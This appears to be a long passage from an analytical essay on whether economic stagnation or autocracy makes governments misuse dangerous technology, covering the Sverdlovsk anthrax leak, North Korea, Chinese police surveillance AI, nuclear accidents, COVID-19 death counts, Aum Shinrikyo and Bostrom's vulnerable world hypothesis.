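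The main purpose of the interviews was to establish where each patient had been before falling ill. When Meselson and colleagues mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April, nearly all fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Contaminated meat was very unlikely to produce this pattern. Farm animals had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

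Five patients helped to establish the date. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at an army base inside it. Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that day but seldom during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the facility had accidentally released the anthrax on 2 April. They could not determine what the staff had been doing or why the accident had happened.

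Boris Yeltsin had been the chief Communist Party official of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, but as president of Russia in late 1991 he had to order an adviser to find out what had caused the epidemic. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". That year he also said publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Convention, and he ordered the programme to stop. Even then, the head of his disarmament committee doubted that the military facility was to blame.

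Zilinskas reports that, despite the admission, senior officials have again claimed since Vladimir Putin became president that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians of the programme, who found that its most important sites remained closed to outsiders and that Russia had made it a crime to disclose information about it. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* considers it uncertain how much of the inherited capability Russia has dismantled. In a 2024 report on arms control, the U.S. State Department judged that Russia and North Korea both had offensive biological weapons programmes, but no international inspector can check this.

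### A programme older than the slowdown

If stagnation had driven the Soviet leaders to build these weapons, the economy should have slowed first. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, finds that Soviet income per head grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1964 to 1973, the first half of Leonid Brezhnev's rule, and by less than 1 per cent a year after that. The country had been catching up with the United States since 1928 but stopped in 1973, when its output per head was about half that of western Europe and a little over a third of the American level.

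The leadership therefore approved the enlarged programme two to four years before the break in growth. Growth had already slowed somewhat from the 1950s, but Harrison attributes that to the end of recovery from the Second World War. The leaders could have been responding to the later stagnation only if they had foreseen it. They may well have worried about falling behind in biology, but that is a separate concern from economic stagnation.

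The Soviet Union was also secretive, reckless and violent towards its own experts earlier, while its economy was expanding. Zilinskas traces its first biological weapons programme to a secret decree of 1928, at the start of the long period of economic catch-up. In 1937 a deputy director of the programme's main institute unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people, and all three died. The government moved the institute away from the capital and continued the work. In those years Stalin's police also arrested many able microbiologists, including the programme's founder, and put some of them to work in prison laboratories.

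Military spending may also have caused some of the slowdown. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found some evidence that the burden of defence contributed modestly to it. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later identified an error in their calculations that substantially changes the results, so this evidence is weak. But the possibility makes the general claim harder to test, since weapons programmes could themselves cause stagnation by taking money and scientists from the civilian economy.

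### North Korea's bombs and stolen money

North Korea fits the argument much better. Its economy lost Soviet support around 1990 and shrank in every year from 1990 to 1998, according to estimates by the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. A famine in the mid-1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people. The government tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and had tested five more by September 2017. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per head is now around one-thirtieth of South Korea's, though it has to work from outside the country because North Korea publishes few statistics.

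North Korea illustrates every mechanism in the argument. Its nuclear programme drew on foreign designs and a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The ruling family can offer most of the population little prosperity and keeps control through the police, the army and prison camps. The country has few trading partners to lose. Its conventional forces are large but old, and nuclear weapons deter South Korea and the United States at a cost that a poor state can afford. North Korea broke the rules more openly than the Soviet Union did, announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its nuclear tests, but it has kept inspectors out since 2009.

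However, North Korea's poverty is partly a result of its weapons. The Security Council tightened sanctions after the tests of 2016 and 2017, and the Bank of Korea estimates that the economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018. Kim Jong Un accepted those losses to keep the bombs. This supports the idea that such a ruler will sacrifice his people's income, but it also means that the country's growth record is not an independent cause of his behaviour.

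The government has also turned to theft. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate that March. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team, which put the thefts from January 2024 to September 2025 at about $2.8 billion. About $1.5 billion of that came from a single attack on the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea.

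These thefts did not decline when the economy improved. The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years, helped by closer ties with Russia, to which the country was sending weapons and troops. Growth that depends on arms sales and theft is unlikely to make a government more law-abiding. Growth through ordinary trade might, because the rulers would then risk losing customers and investors if they broke the law.

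North Korea has almost no AI industry of its own, but it too has borrowed from abroad, using some of the world's best AI systems for fraud. Its government sends out thousands of computer specialists who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send home their pay. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of them were using AI and face-swapping software to disguise themselves in video interviews. That August, the American AI company Anthropic reported that North Korean workers with little programming skill or English had used its models to pass technical interviews and then keep the jobs.

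### Facial recognition and the police in China

A government can also use new technology against its own people, and the best data on this come from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether protests lead Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, whether the purchases reduce later protests, and whether the firms that win the contracts become more innovative.

Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched these with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and identified 7,837 Chinese firms that made facial-recognition systems. About 28,000 of the contracts were between these firms and police or other security agencies. The researchers could use this data to compare the same prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, at different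 times.

After a quarter with more unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

A simple comparison could mislead, because an expanding city might have both more protests and more police spending for unrelated reasons. Beraja and colleagues therefore used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest in each prefecture. Officials do not control the weather, but thunder or rain can affect whether a local protest happens on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether this predicted unrest also led to purchases. It did, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38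 standard deviations.

Weather also let them test whether the technology worked. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with a lot of AI and places with little would be unfair. The study asked instead whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more AI. The main estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police AI already bought)

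In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police AI was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many cameras, but cameras without AI had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools or banks had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect well-run or modern local governments.

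The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases prevent unrest. The estimate of 0.23 is imprecise, although it becomes more precise when the researchers account for differences in population. The data also count only reported events. Beraja and colleagues defend the data by noting that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity. Still, fewer reported protests could mean that people are afraid to protest rather than more content.

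Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it would have otherwise, an increase of nearly half. Some were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think that access to government data and revenue explains part of this. The government's purchases give it a tool of control and pay for the development of better ones. The researchers compare this with Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments also supported inventions that strengthened them.

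The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. But their findings weaken the view that low growth leads to misuse. China's economy grew by 6 to 7 per cent a year through most of the period, and the researchers found the link between unrest and purchases after allowing for differences in local output and government revenue. The government invested in force even though it could offer prosperity, and growth helped to pay for it. The findings also weaken the comforting idea that dictators must rely on other countries' inventions, since their own spending on control can fund invention at home.

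### What surveillance cannot tell a ruler

Many scholars of dictatorship argue that autocrats lack accurate information. People hide their opinions to avoid punishment, and officials conceal failures that could get them dismissed. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because the more a ruler frightens people, the less he knows what they really think. Censorship makes this worse by removing a source of news that his officials do not control.

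Police can use facial recognition to find out who attended a protest or where a suspect has gone, but not whether a laboratory director has concealed an accident or a factory has falsified its output. A ruler may therefore know more about his opponents than about the dangerous technology his government runs.

Soviet economic statistics could be far wrong even when nobody was hiding a disaster. Planners judged managers by their production figures, which gave managers a reason to distort them. According to official figures, national output in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level, but the CIA estimated that it was only 5.8 times. For the early 1980s, the official growth rate was about 3.5 per cent a year, the CIA's estimate was under 2 per cent, and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin's was under 1 per cent. The argument that stagnation makes rulers dangerous assumes that they know how badly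 their economy is doing, but official figures could have misled Soviet rulers.

Sverdlovsk was a more immediate failure. It is unclear how much the leaders in Moscow knew in April 1979, but the army withheld information that the doctors treating the victims needed. The secrecy was meant to deceive foreign governments, but it also misled the people trying to limit the harm. Secrecy also delayed warnings after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986.

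Autocrats can get better information about their officials without giving up power. Beraja and colleagues cite the political scientist Peter Lorentzen, who argues that allowing the press to report local protests helps China's central government find out what local officials are hiding. This would explain why censors tolerate some bad news. Such reporting is less useful for overseeing military laboratories, because the central government itself wants to keep them secret and the public seldom knows enough about them to protest.

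Better surveillance could therefore make a dictatorship last longer without making it safer. If police can prevent protests before they start, the ruler loses one of the few signals he cannot easily ignore. AI might help him detect false reports by comparing them with satellite images, electricity use or hospital admissions, but only if someone is willing to tell him what the comparison shows.

### Poverty, prosperity and the kind of government

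The poorest dictatorships have seldom built advanced weapons, however badly they treat their citizens, because poverty limits what a government can do. The Soviet programme needed dozens of institutes and a large supply of trained scientists, and North Korea took about twenty years from starting its main reactor to its first nuclear test.

As a made-up example, suppose that the danger from a state is its ability to build a weapon multiplied by its willingness to misuse it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A prosperous state with an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.1 scores 0.09, as does a very poor state with those values reversed. A middling state with 0.5 on both scores 0.25, so the greatest danger comes from countries that are developed enough to build weapons but have stopped getting richer. If cheaper technology then raises the poor state's ability to 0.4, its score rises to 0.36 and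 it becomes the most dangerous of the three. The low-growth argument is therefore likely to become stronger as dangerous technology gets cheaper, provided that willingness falls as countries prosper.

Democracies have also built weapons of mass destruction. The United States, whose economy had grown quickly during the war, made the first atomic bombs and remains the only country to have used them in war. It also had a biological weapons programme until 1969, and Britain, Canada and France had their own at various times. The ability to build such weapons and a fear of enemies explain these programmes better than slow growth or dictatorship. The use of the atomic bomb refutes any claim that free and prosperous countries will not use such weapons. It doesn't show that democracies are as likely as dictatorships to break a treaty in peacetime, since no treaty banned the bomb in 1945.

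The effects of low growth and dictatorship cannot be separated by studying only a few countries, because the most alarming cases have both. Japan is a democracy that has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and it has the scientists and nuclear industry to build a bomb but has not done so. This is some evidence that slow growth alone is not enough to make a country build nuclear weapons, although Japan also has American military protection and the memory of Hiroshima.

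The Soviet Union offers a more useful comparison, because its system of government stayed much the same while its growth changed. It started a secret biological weapons programme as its economy began to catch up, enlarged it while incomes were still rising, and continued it through the stagnation. The programme was exposed and officially ended in 1992, after one-party rule had collapsed and while the economy was shrinking far faster than it ever had under Brezhnev. If low growth had been the main cause, that should have been the most dangerous time. Secrecy and unchecked power explain this violation better than the growth rate does, though the economic collapse created a separate danger that unpaid weapons scientists might sell their skills abroad.

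## How democracies and autocracies handled accidents and epidemics, 1975–2023

If liberal institutions push rulers to protect the public, countries that have them should have coped better with accidents, epidemics and natural disasters. Nuclear accidents allow an unusually direct comparison, because reactors melted down in the United States in 1979, in the Soviet Union in 1986 and in Japan in 2011.

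### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the thick containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, where the operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

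On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded when its operators tried to shut it down during a safety test. Its control rods had graphite tips that could briefly raise the power as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but nobody made the danger clear to Chernobyl's operators. The authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. They said nothing to the world until 28 April, when workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Many children went on drinking contaminated milk, which caused most of the thousands of thyroid cancers that followed.

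On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose owner, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. TEPCO's staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but the company ordered more study and gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and senior officials often retired to jobs in the industry. When an inspector reported falsified safety records in 2000, the regulator passed his name to TEPCO.

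| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the danger beforehand? | Engineers at the manufacturer | Reactor designers and some officials | TEPCO managers, and the regulator in part |
| Whom did they tell afterwards? | The state within hours, and local radio reported it the same morning | The public after two days, and then very little | The public at once, but officials held back radiation forecasts for nearly two weeks |
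| Who investigated? | A presidential commission of outsiders, among others | A government commission, which mostly blamed the operators | A commission appointed by parliament, among others |
| What changed? | Operator training, control rooms and emergency plans | Control rods and fuel, and a treaty on reporting accidents | A more independent regulator and stricter rules, with every reactor shut for a time |

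The two democracies were not much better at prevention. In all three countries, someone understood the fault years earlier, but the warning stopped inside an organisation. Japan's elections helped little because one party had governed almost continuously from 1955 to 2009 and few voters chose candidates for their position on tsunami walls. Japan had the courts and newspapers expected of a liberal state, but it lacked a regulator willing to challenge the companies.

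The democracies did better after an accident. American reporters and state officials stopped relying on the owner's reassurances by the first evening. Japan's parliamentary commission held public hearings and concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, naming collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO as a cause. Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a fairly frank account of Chernobyl in August 1986 but played down the design faults. The experts had to revise their report in 1992, after more evidence came out. By then a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director and two of his engineers to ten years in prison camps.

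Politics explains only part of the difference in harm. Chernobyl's reactor lacked a containment building like the American reactor's, so even an honest government would have faced a much larger release. The Soviet state was also good at mobilising people. It sent hundreds of thousands of workers to clean up, and they enclosed the wrecked reactor in about seven months.

### Two cases of restraint

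In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause some work with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

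In 1976, the U.S. National Institutes of Health turned this into rules for the research it funded. The elected city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's work for several months while a panel of ordinary residents studied it, then allowed it under local rules. Freedom of speech helped because scientists could raise an alarm about their own field without losing their jobs.

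However, the pause was short and required little sacrifice, and scientists relaxed the rules within a few years as the accidents they feared did not happen. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly adding genetic engineering to its weapons programme. A voluntary code among scientists could not restrain that government, which most needed restraint.

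The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bound states to cut their use of CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, had warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but Britain and France, also democracies, protected their own manufacturers for years. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries signed the protocol, agreeing to halve their CFC use. The Soviet Union signed it that December, and the members soon agreed to end CFC use altogether. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

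Ozone depletion was an easy problem in several ways. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. They could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a government could not profit by refusing to join. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch.

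Members could also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell again. Autocracies can evidently keep an agreement that is easy to obey and hard to break in secret. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty, which had neither of these features.

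### Disaster deaths and growth figures

Economists have compared many countries because a few famous cases could mislead. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied yearly disaster deaths in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Rich nations had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and nations with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

Wealth makes this hard to interpret, because most rich countries are democracies and money buys stronger buildings and better hospitals under any government. Capable officials may also deserve some of the credit. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reports that countries with larger public sectors suffer less harm from extreme events, as do countries that raise more of their revenue from income tax. To collect income tax, a government must know who its citizens are and what they earn, which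 helps it warn and rescue them in a disaster. Causation may also run the other way, because a badly handled disaster can bring down a government or frighten away investors.

False reporting would bias such comparisons in favour of autocracies, since a government that conceals half its deaths looks twice as safe. The size of this bias is hard to measure for disasters, but Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, estimated it for economic growth using night lights, which increase as economies grow and which satellites record independently of governments. For the same percentage increase in night lights, reported output rose by a larger percentage in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

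According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which has the same title, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The institute gives the example of an autocracy that grows by 2 per cent a year but reports 2.7 per cent. After ten years, it would claim total growth of 31 per cent instead of the actual 22 per cent.

In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez tested whether the same growth produces less light in autocracies because their economies are different. Differences in industry, urbanisation, electrification and the skill of statistical offices did not explain the gap. The timing also points to manipulation, because the gap widened in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became too rich to qualify for foreign aid and so no longer gained from looking poor. Martinez told the Harris School of Public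 Policy that autocracies inflate figures for public investment and government spending, which nobody outside can check, but not trade figures, which their trading partners can check. There is the same reason to be suspicious of a safety record that only the government can see.

### Counting the dead in the COVID-19 pandemic

Every government faced the Covid-19 pandemic within a few months, and autocracies seemed to do better at first. An analysis on Transforming Society, the blog of a British academic publisher, estimated that democracies had 71 per cent more deaths per head than autocracies in the first 100 days, after allowing for differences in exposure to the virus.

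Official counts of epidemic deaths depend on how much a country tests, how it defines such a death, and whether it reports honestly. Researchers therefore prefer excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause minus the number expected from earlier years. A government can hide these only by falsifying or withholding its whole register of deaths. Turkey, for example, stopped publishing its totals.

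Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared official COVID-19 death counts in up to 175 countries with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021. They divided the countries at the midpoint of a democracy scale.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | 91 more democratic countries | 81 more autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 116 | 39 |
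| Missing from the official count | 51 | 152 |
| Sum of the two | 167 | 191 |

Democracies reported about three times as many deaths as autocracies, but had slightly fewer once unreported deaths are included. Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear link between democracy and excess deaths after allowing for income, age, population density and other factors.

They did find a strong link between state capacity and excess deaths. Other things being equal, a country with the most impartial and rule-abiding officials had about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than one with the least. Democracy was associated with fewer deaths in countries whose administration was at least about as good as Mexico's or Poland's, but possibly with more deaths where administration was worst. Capacity made no clear difference in the harshest autocracies. These results fit the theory that elections give rulers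 a reason to save lives and good officials give them the means.

Part of what Knutsen and Kolvani call capacity is arguably liberal, since officials who follow the rules and treat people impartially are close to what defenders of the rule of law want. The result therefore counts less against liberal institutions than it may seem to. Knutsen and Kolvani got similar results with a broader index of capacity once they included the other factors. A more serious weakness is that *The Economist* used a computer model with 121 indicators to estimate excess deaths in countries without good registers. Some of these indicators were measures of democracy, which could distort the comparison.

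Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, analysed monthly World Health Organization estimates of excess deaths from March 2020 to December 2021, controlling for infection rates, age, vaccination, income and the strictness of lockdowns. The most autocratic countries undercounted deaths by about 12.7 more per 100,000 people a month than the most democratic. In the 93 countries with usable death registers, more democratic countries also tended to have fewer excess deaths, but this estimate was imprecise. Across all 158 countries, the estimated difference was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neumayer and Plümper conclude that democracies had an advantage, but their evidence for this is too weak, and much weaker than their evidence against an autocratic advantage.

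Excess deaths are also an imperfect measure of COVID-19 deaths. Lockdowns nearly eliminated influenza and reduced traffic accidents, which offset some COVID-19 deaths in the total, while overcrowded hospitals led to more deaths from other causes. A gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths can also come from a shortage of tests rather than deliberate undercounting. But politics seems to contribute too. Research on Russia's regions published by the Cato Institute found that the strength of civil society and the quality of regional institutions determined how far officials manipulated the death count. Comparing regions is fairer in some respects than comparing countries, because law and culture vary less within a country.

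Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a clearer benefit from democracy across 80 countries in 2020, before most people could get a vaccine. Countries with higher democracy scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, with a correlation of −0.45. But only ten of the 80 countries were authoritarian, so the study mostly compares better democracies with worse ones. Its democracy index also includes how well the government functions, which Knutsen and Kolvani tried to separate from democracy itself.

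Trust may matter as much as state capacity. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* linked trust in government and in other people to lower Covid-19 infection rates, but found only small effects of state capacity. The Niskanen Center extended that analysis with better data on unreported deaths and confirmed that trust was important, but found a larger role for capacity. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* links both trust and capacity to lower deaths, and finds capacity more important than a government's accountability to its citizens.

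People lose trust in a government that handles an epidemic badly, so low trust in a 2021 survey could be a result of a poor response rather than a cause of it. *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* therefore uses surveys from before the pandemic. Even those surveys can't show that trust itself saved lives, because people may trust their officials for being competent. Wealth may change the effect of democracy. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* describes a study of 185 countries in which democracy was associated with less spread of the virus in rich countries and more in poor ones.

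### The case for acting fast

These averages don't rule out a capable dictatorship doing better than most democracies. China built a hospital in Wuhan in about ten days and confined tens of millions of people with almost no notice. Knutsen and Kolvani cite research that found democracies waited for more deaths before imposing lockdowns. When infections double every few days, a government that spends two weeks debating may face an epidemic many times larger, since ten infections become 320 after five doublings.

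China's later experience both supports and weakens this argument. Its leaders kept their strict policy long after vaccines became available but failed to get enough old people vaccinated, then dropped the policy almost overnight in December 2022. One study estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the following two months, far above the official count. That is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, well under half the American rate for the whole pandemic. So China's controls probably saved a great many lives, despite the disastrous end.

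But China had also lost time early on. After the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 it had built an advanced network for reporting infectious diseases, yet officials silenced doctors in Wuhan who tried to raise the alarm. New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea, which have free elections and a free press, all acted quickly and had low death rates in the first two years. Speed seems to depend on preparation and capable officials at least as much as on the power to ignore opponents.

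Climate change is a harder case for democracies, because they have had decades to act. Scientists publicly warned the U.S. Congress in 1988, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2023. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it, and France abandoned a fuel tax rise in 2018 after mass protests. Voters in both countries opposed these taxes using the powers that are supposed to keep them safe. The taxes would mostly have benefited foreigners and people not yet born, who could not vote.

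Autocracies have not solved climate change either. China installed over 200 gigawatts of solar power in 2023, more than any other country, and its cheap panels help everyone cut emissions. But China also produces about a third of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and has kept building coal plants, while emissions in the European Union have fallen by over a third since 1990. The slow response to climate change is therefore good evidence that elections do not make governments care about the distant future, but it gives little reason to think that dictators care about it.

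### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

Most of the advantages of democracy in these cases came after the first deaths, when reporters asked questions, commissions published their findings and voters changed the government. Japan could replace its nuclear regulator after Fukushima because the country survived the accident, but none of these responses would help after human extinction.

Records of ordinary disasters, which are frequent and small, also cannot reveal a rare, enormous risk. Suppose an institution saves 500 lives a year in floods and fires but adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. The added risk amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year, sixteen times the number of lives saved, but a century of records would almost certainly show only the benefit. Free publication of dangerous science could be such a case, and so could a secret weapons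 programme that keeps a ruler's neighbours at peace for decades.

The lessons about handling warnings apply best to transformative technology. The stuck valve in Ohio, the test in Lithuania and TEPCO's wave calculation all came before the disasters and harmed nobody. Even when a disaster would be unrecoverable, a government can learn from such warnings if engineers can report them safely and someone outside the organisation has the power to act. Free countries have an advantage in reporting because scientists and newspapers are harder to silence there, but Three Mile Island and Fukushima show that they can still fail to give outsiders that power. Asilomar and Montreal are more encouraging because people acted before the worst had happened, though the scientists at Asilomar gave up only a few months of work and the chemical companies affected by Montreal had something else to sell.

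## Cheap weapons of mass harm and the case for surveillance, 2000–2026

In the twentieth century, only governments and a few large organisations could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a free country could leave its citizens a great deal of privacy. If small groups could cause mass death cheaply, even an honest government that answered to its voters might fail to protect them, because it did not know what a few of them were doing at home.

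Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, popularised this worry in his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy expected genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) to require little more than knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and he found some hope in the American decision to end its biological weapons programme. But the Soviet Union had secretly broken the treaty that followed, and it would also be hard to check compliance by private companies that guard their discoveries.

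### Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese police

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, had prophesied a final war. The movement had about 10,000 members in Japan, some of them trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It had also tried several times to spread disease, with no known casualties.

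Japan's freedoms had helped the group. In 1989 the Tokyo authorities recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which brought it tax benefits and made officials wary of interfering, since the pre-war state had persecuted religious minorities. That November, members murdered a lawyer who was working against the group, along with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in the family's flat but failed to follow it up. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and the police long suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Late that year investigators found traces of sarin near an Aum compound, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day 1995. The police were preparing to raid Aum when it attacked the subway, partly to disrupt the raid.

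Aum had money, expertise and years of freedom to operate, and it still killed far fewer people than Asahara wanted. With an easier method it could have killed many more. But a competent murder investigation in 1989, using ordinary search warrants, might have stopped the group without surveillance of Japan's whole population.

Japan had no law against making sarin until parliament passed one about a month after the subway attack. A court dissolved Aum's religious corporation in October 1995. An independent commission refused the government's request to ban the group altogether in 1997 because it saw too little evidence of future danger. Parliament instead passed a law in 1999 that lets officials inspect the premises of groups that have committed mass murder. Aum's successors have been under this supervision since 2000 and have not carried out another mass attack.

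### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

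He uses nuclear physics to illustrate the luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, any capable science student could eventually have worked out how to destroy a city. A government that wanted to keep the secret would have had to close physics departments without explaining why, and some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason.

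The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
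- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have widely varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks that even people who distrust governments would accept far more surveillance to prevent destruction on this scale. He claims only that nobody has good grounds to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

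He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it | "Easy nukes": individuals can make nuclear bombs from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors, mainly states, have strong incentives to use their most destructive weapons | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first can destroy the enemy's missiles and escape retaliation |
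| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead by mistake | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into a strange form of matter |

Experts do make mistakes of the last kind. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

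Cheap weapons held by small groups belong to Bostrom's Type 1, where the easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

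### Why he turns to policing and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing that prevents nearly every attack, and effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technological development because he thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he supports avoiding particular lines of research.

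He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are a million such people, and the number required could be anything from one to a million, with each doubling equally likely. That range contains about 20 doublings. Halving the number of would-be attackers would prevent devastation only if the number required is between 500,000 and a million, which is one doubling in 20, or 5 per cent.

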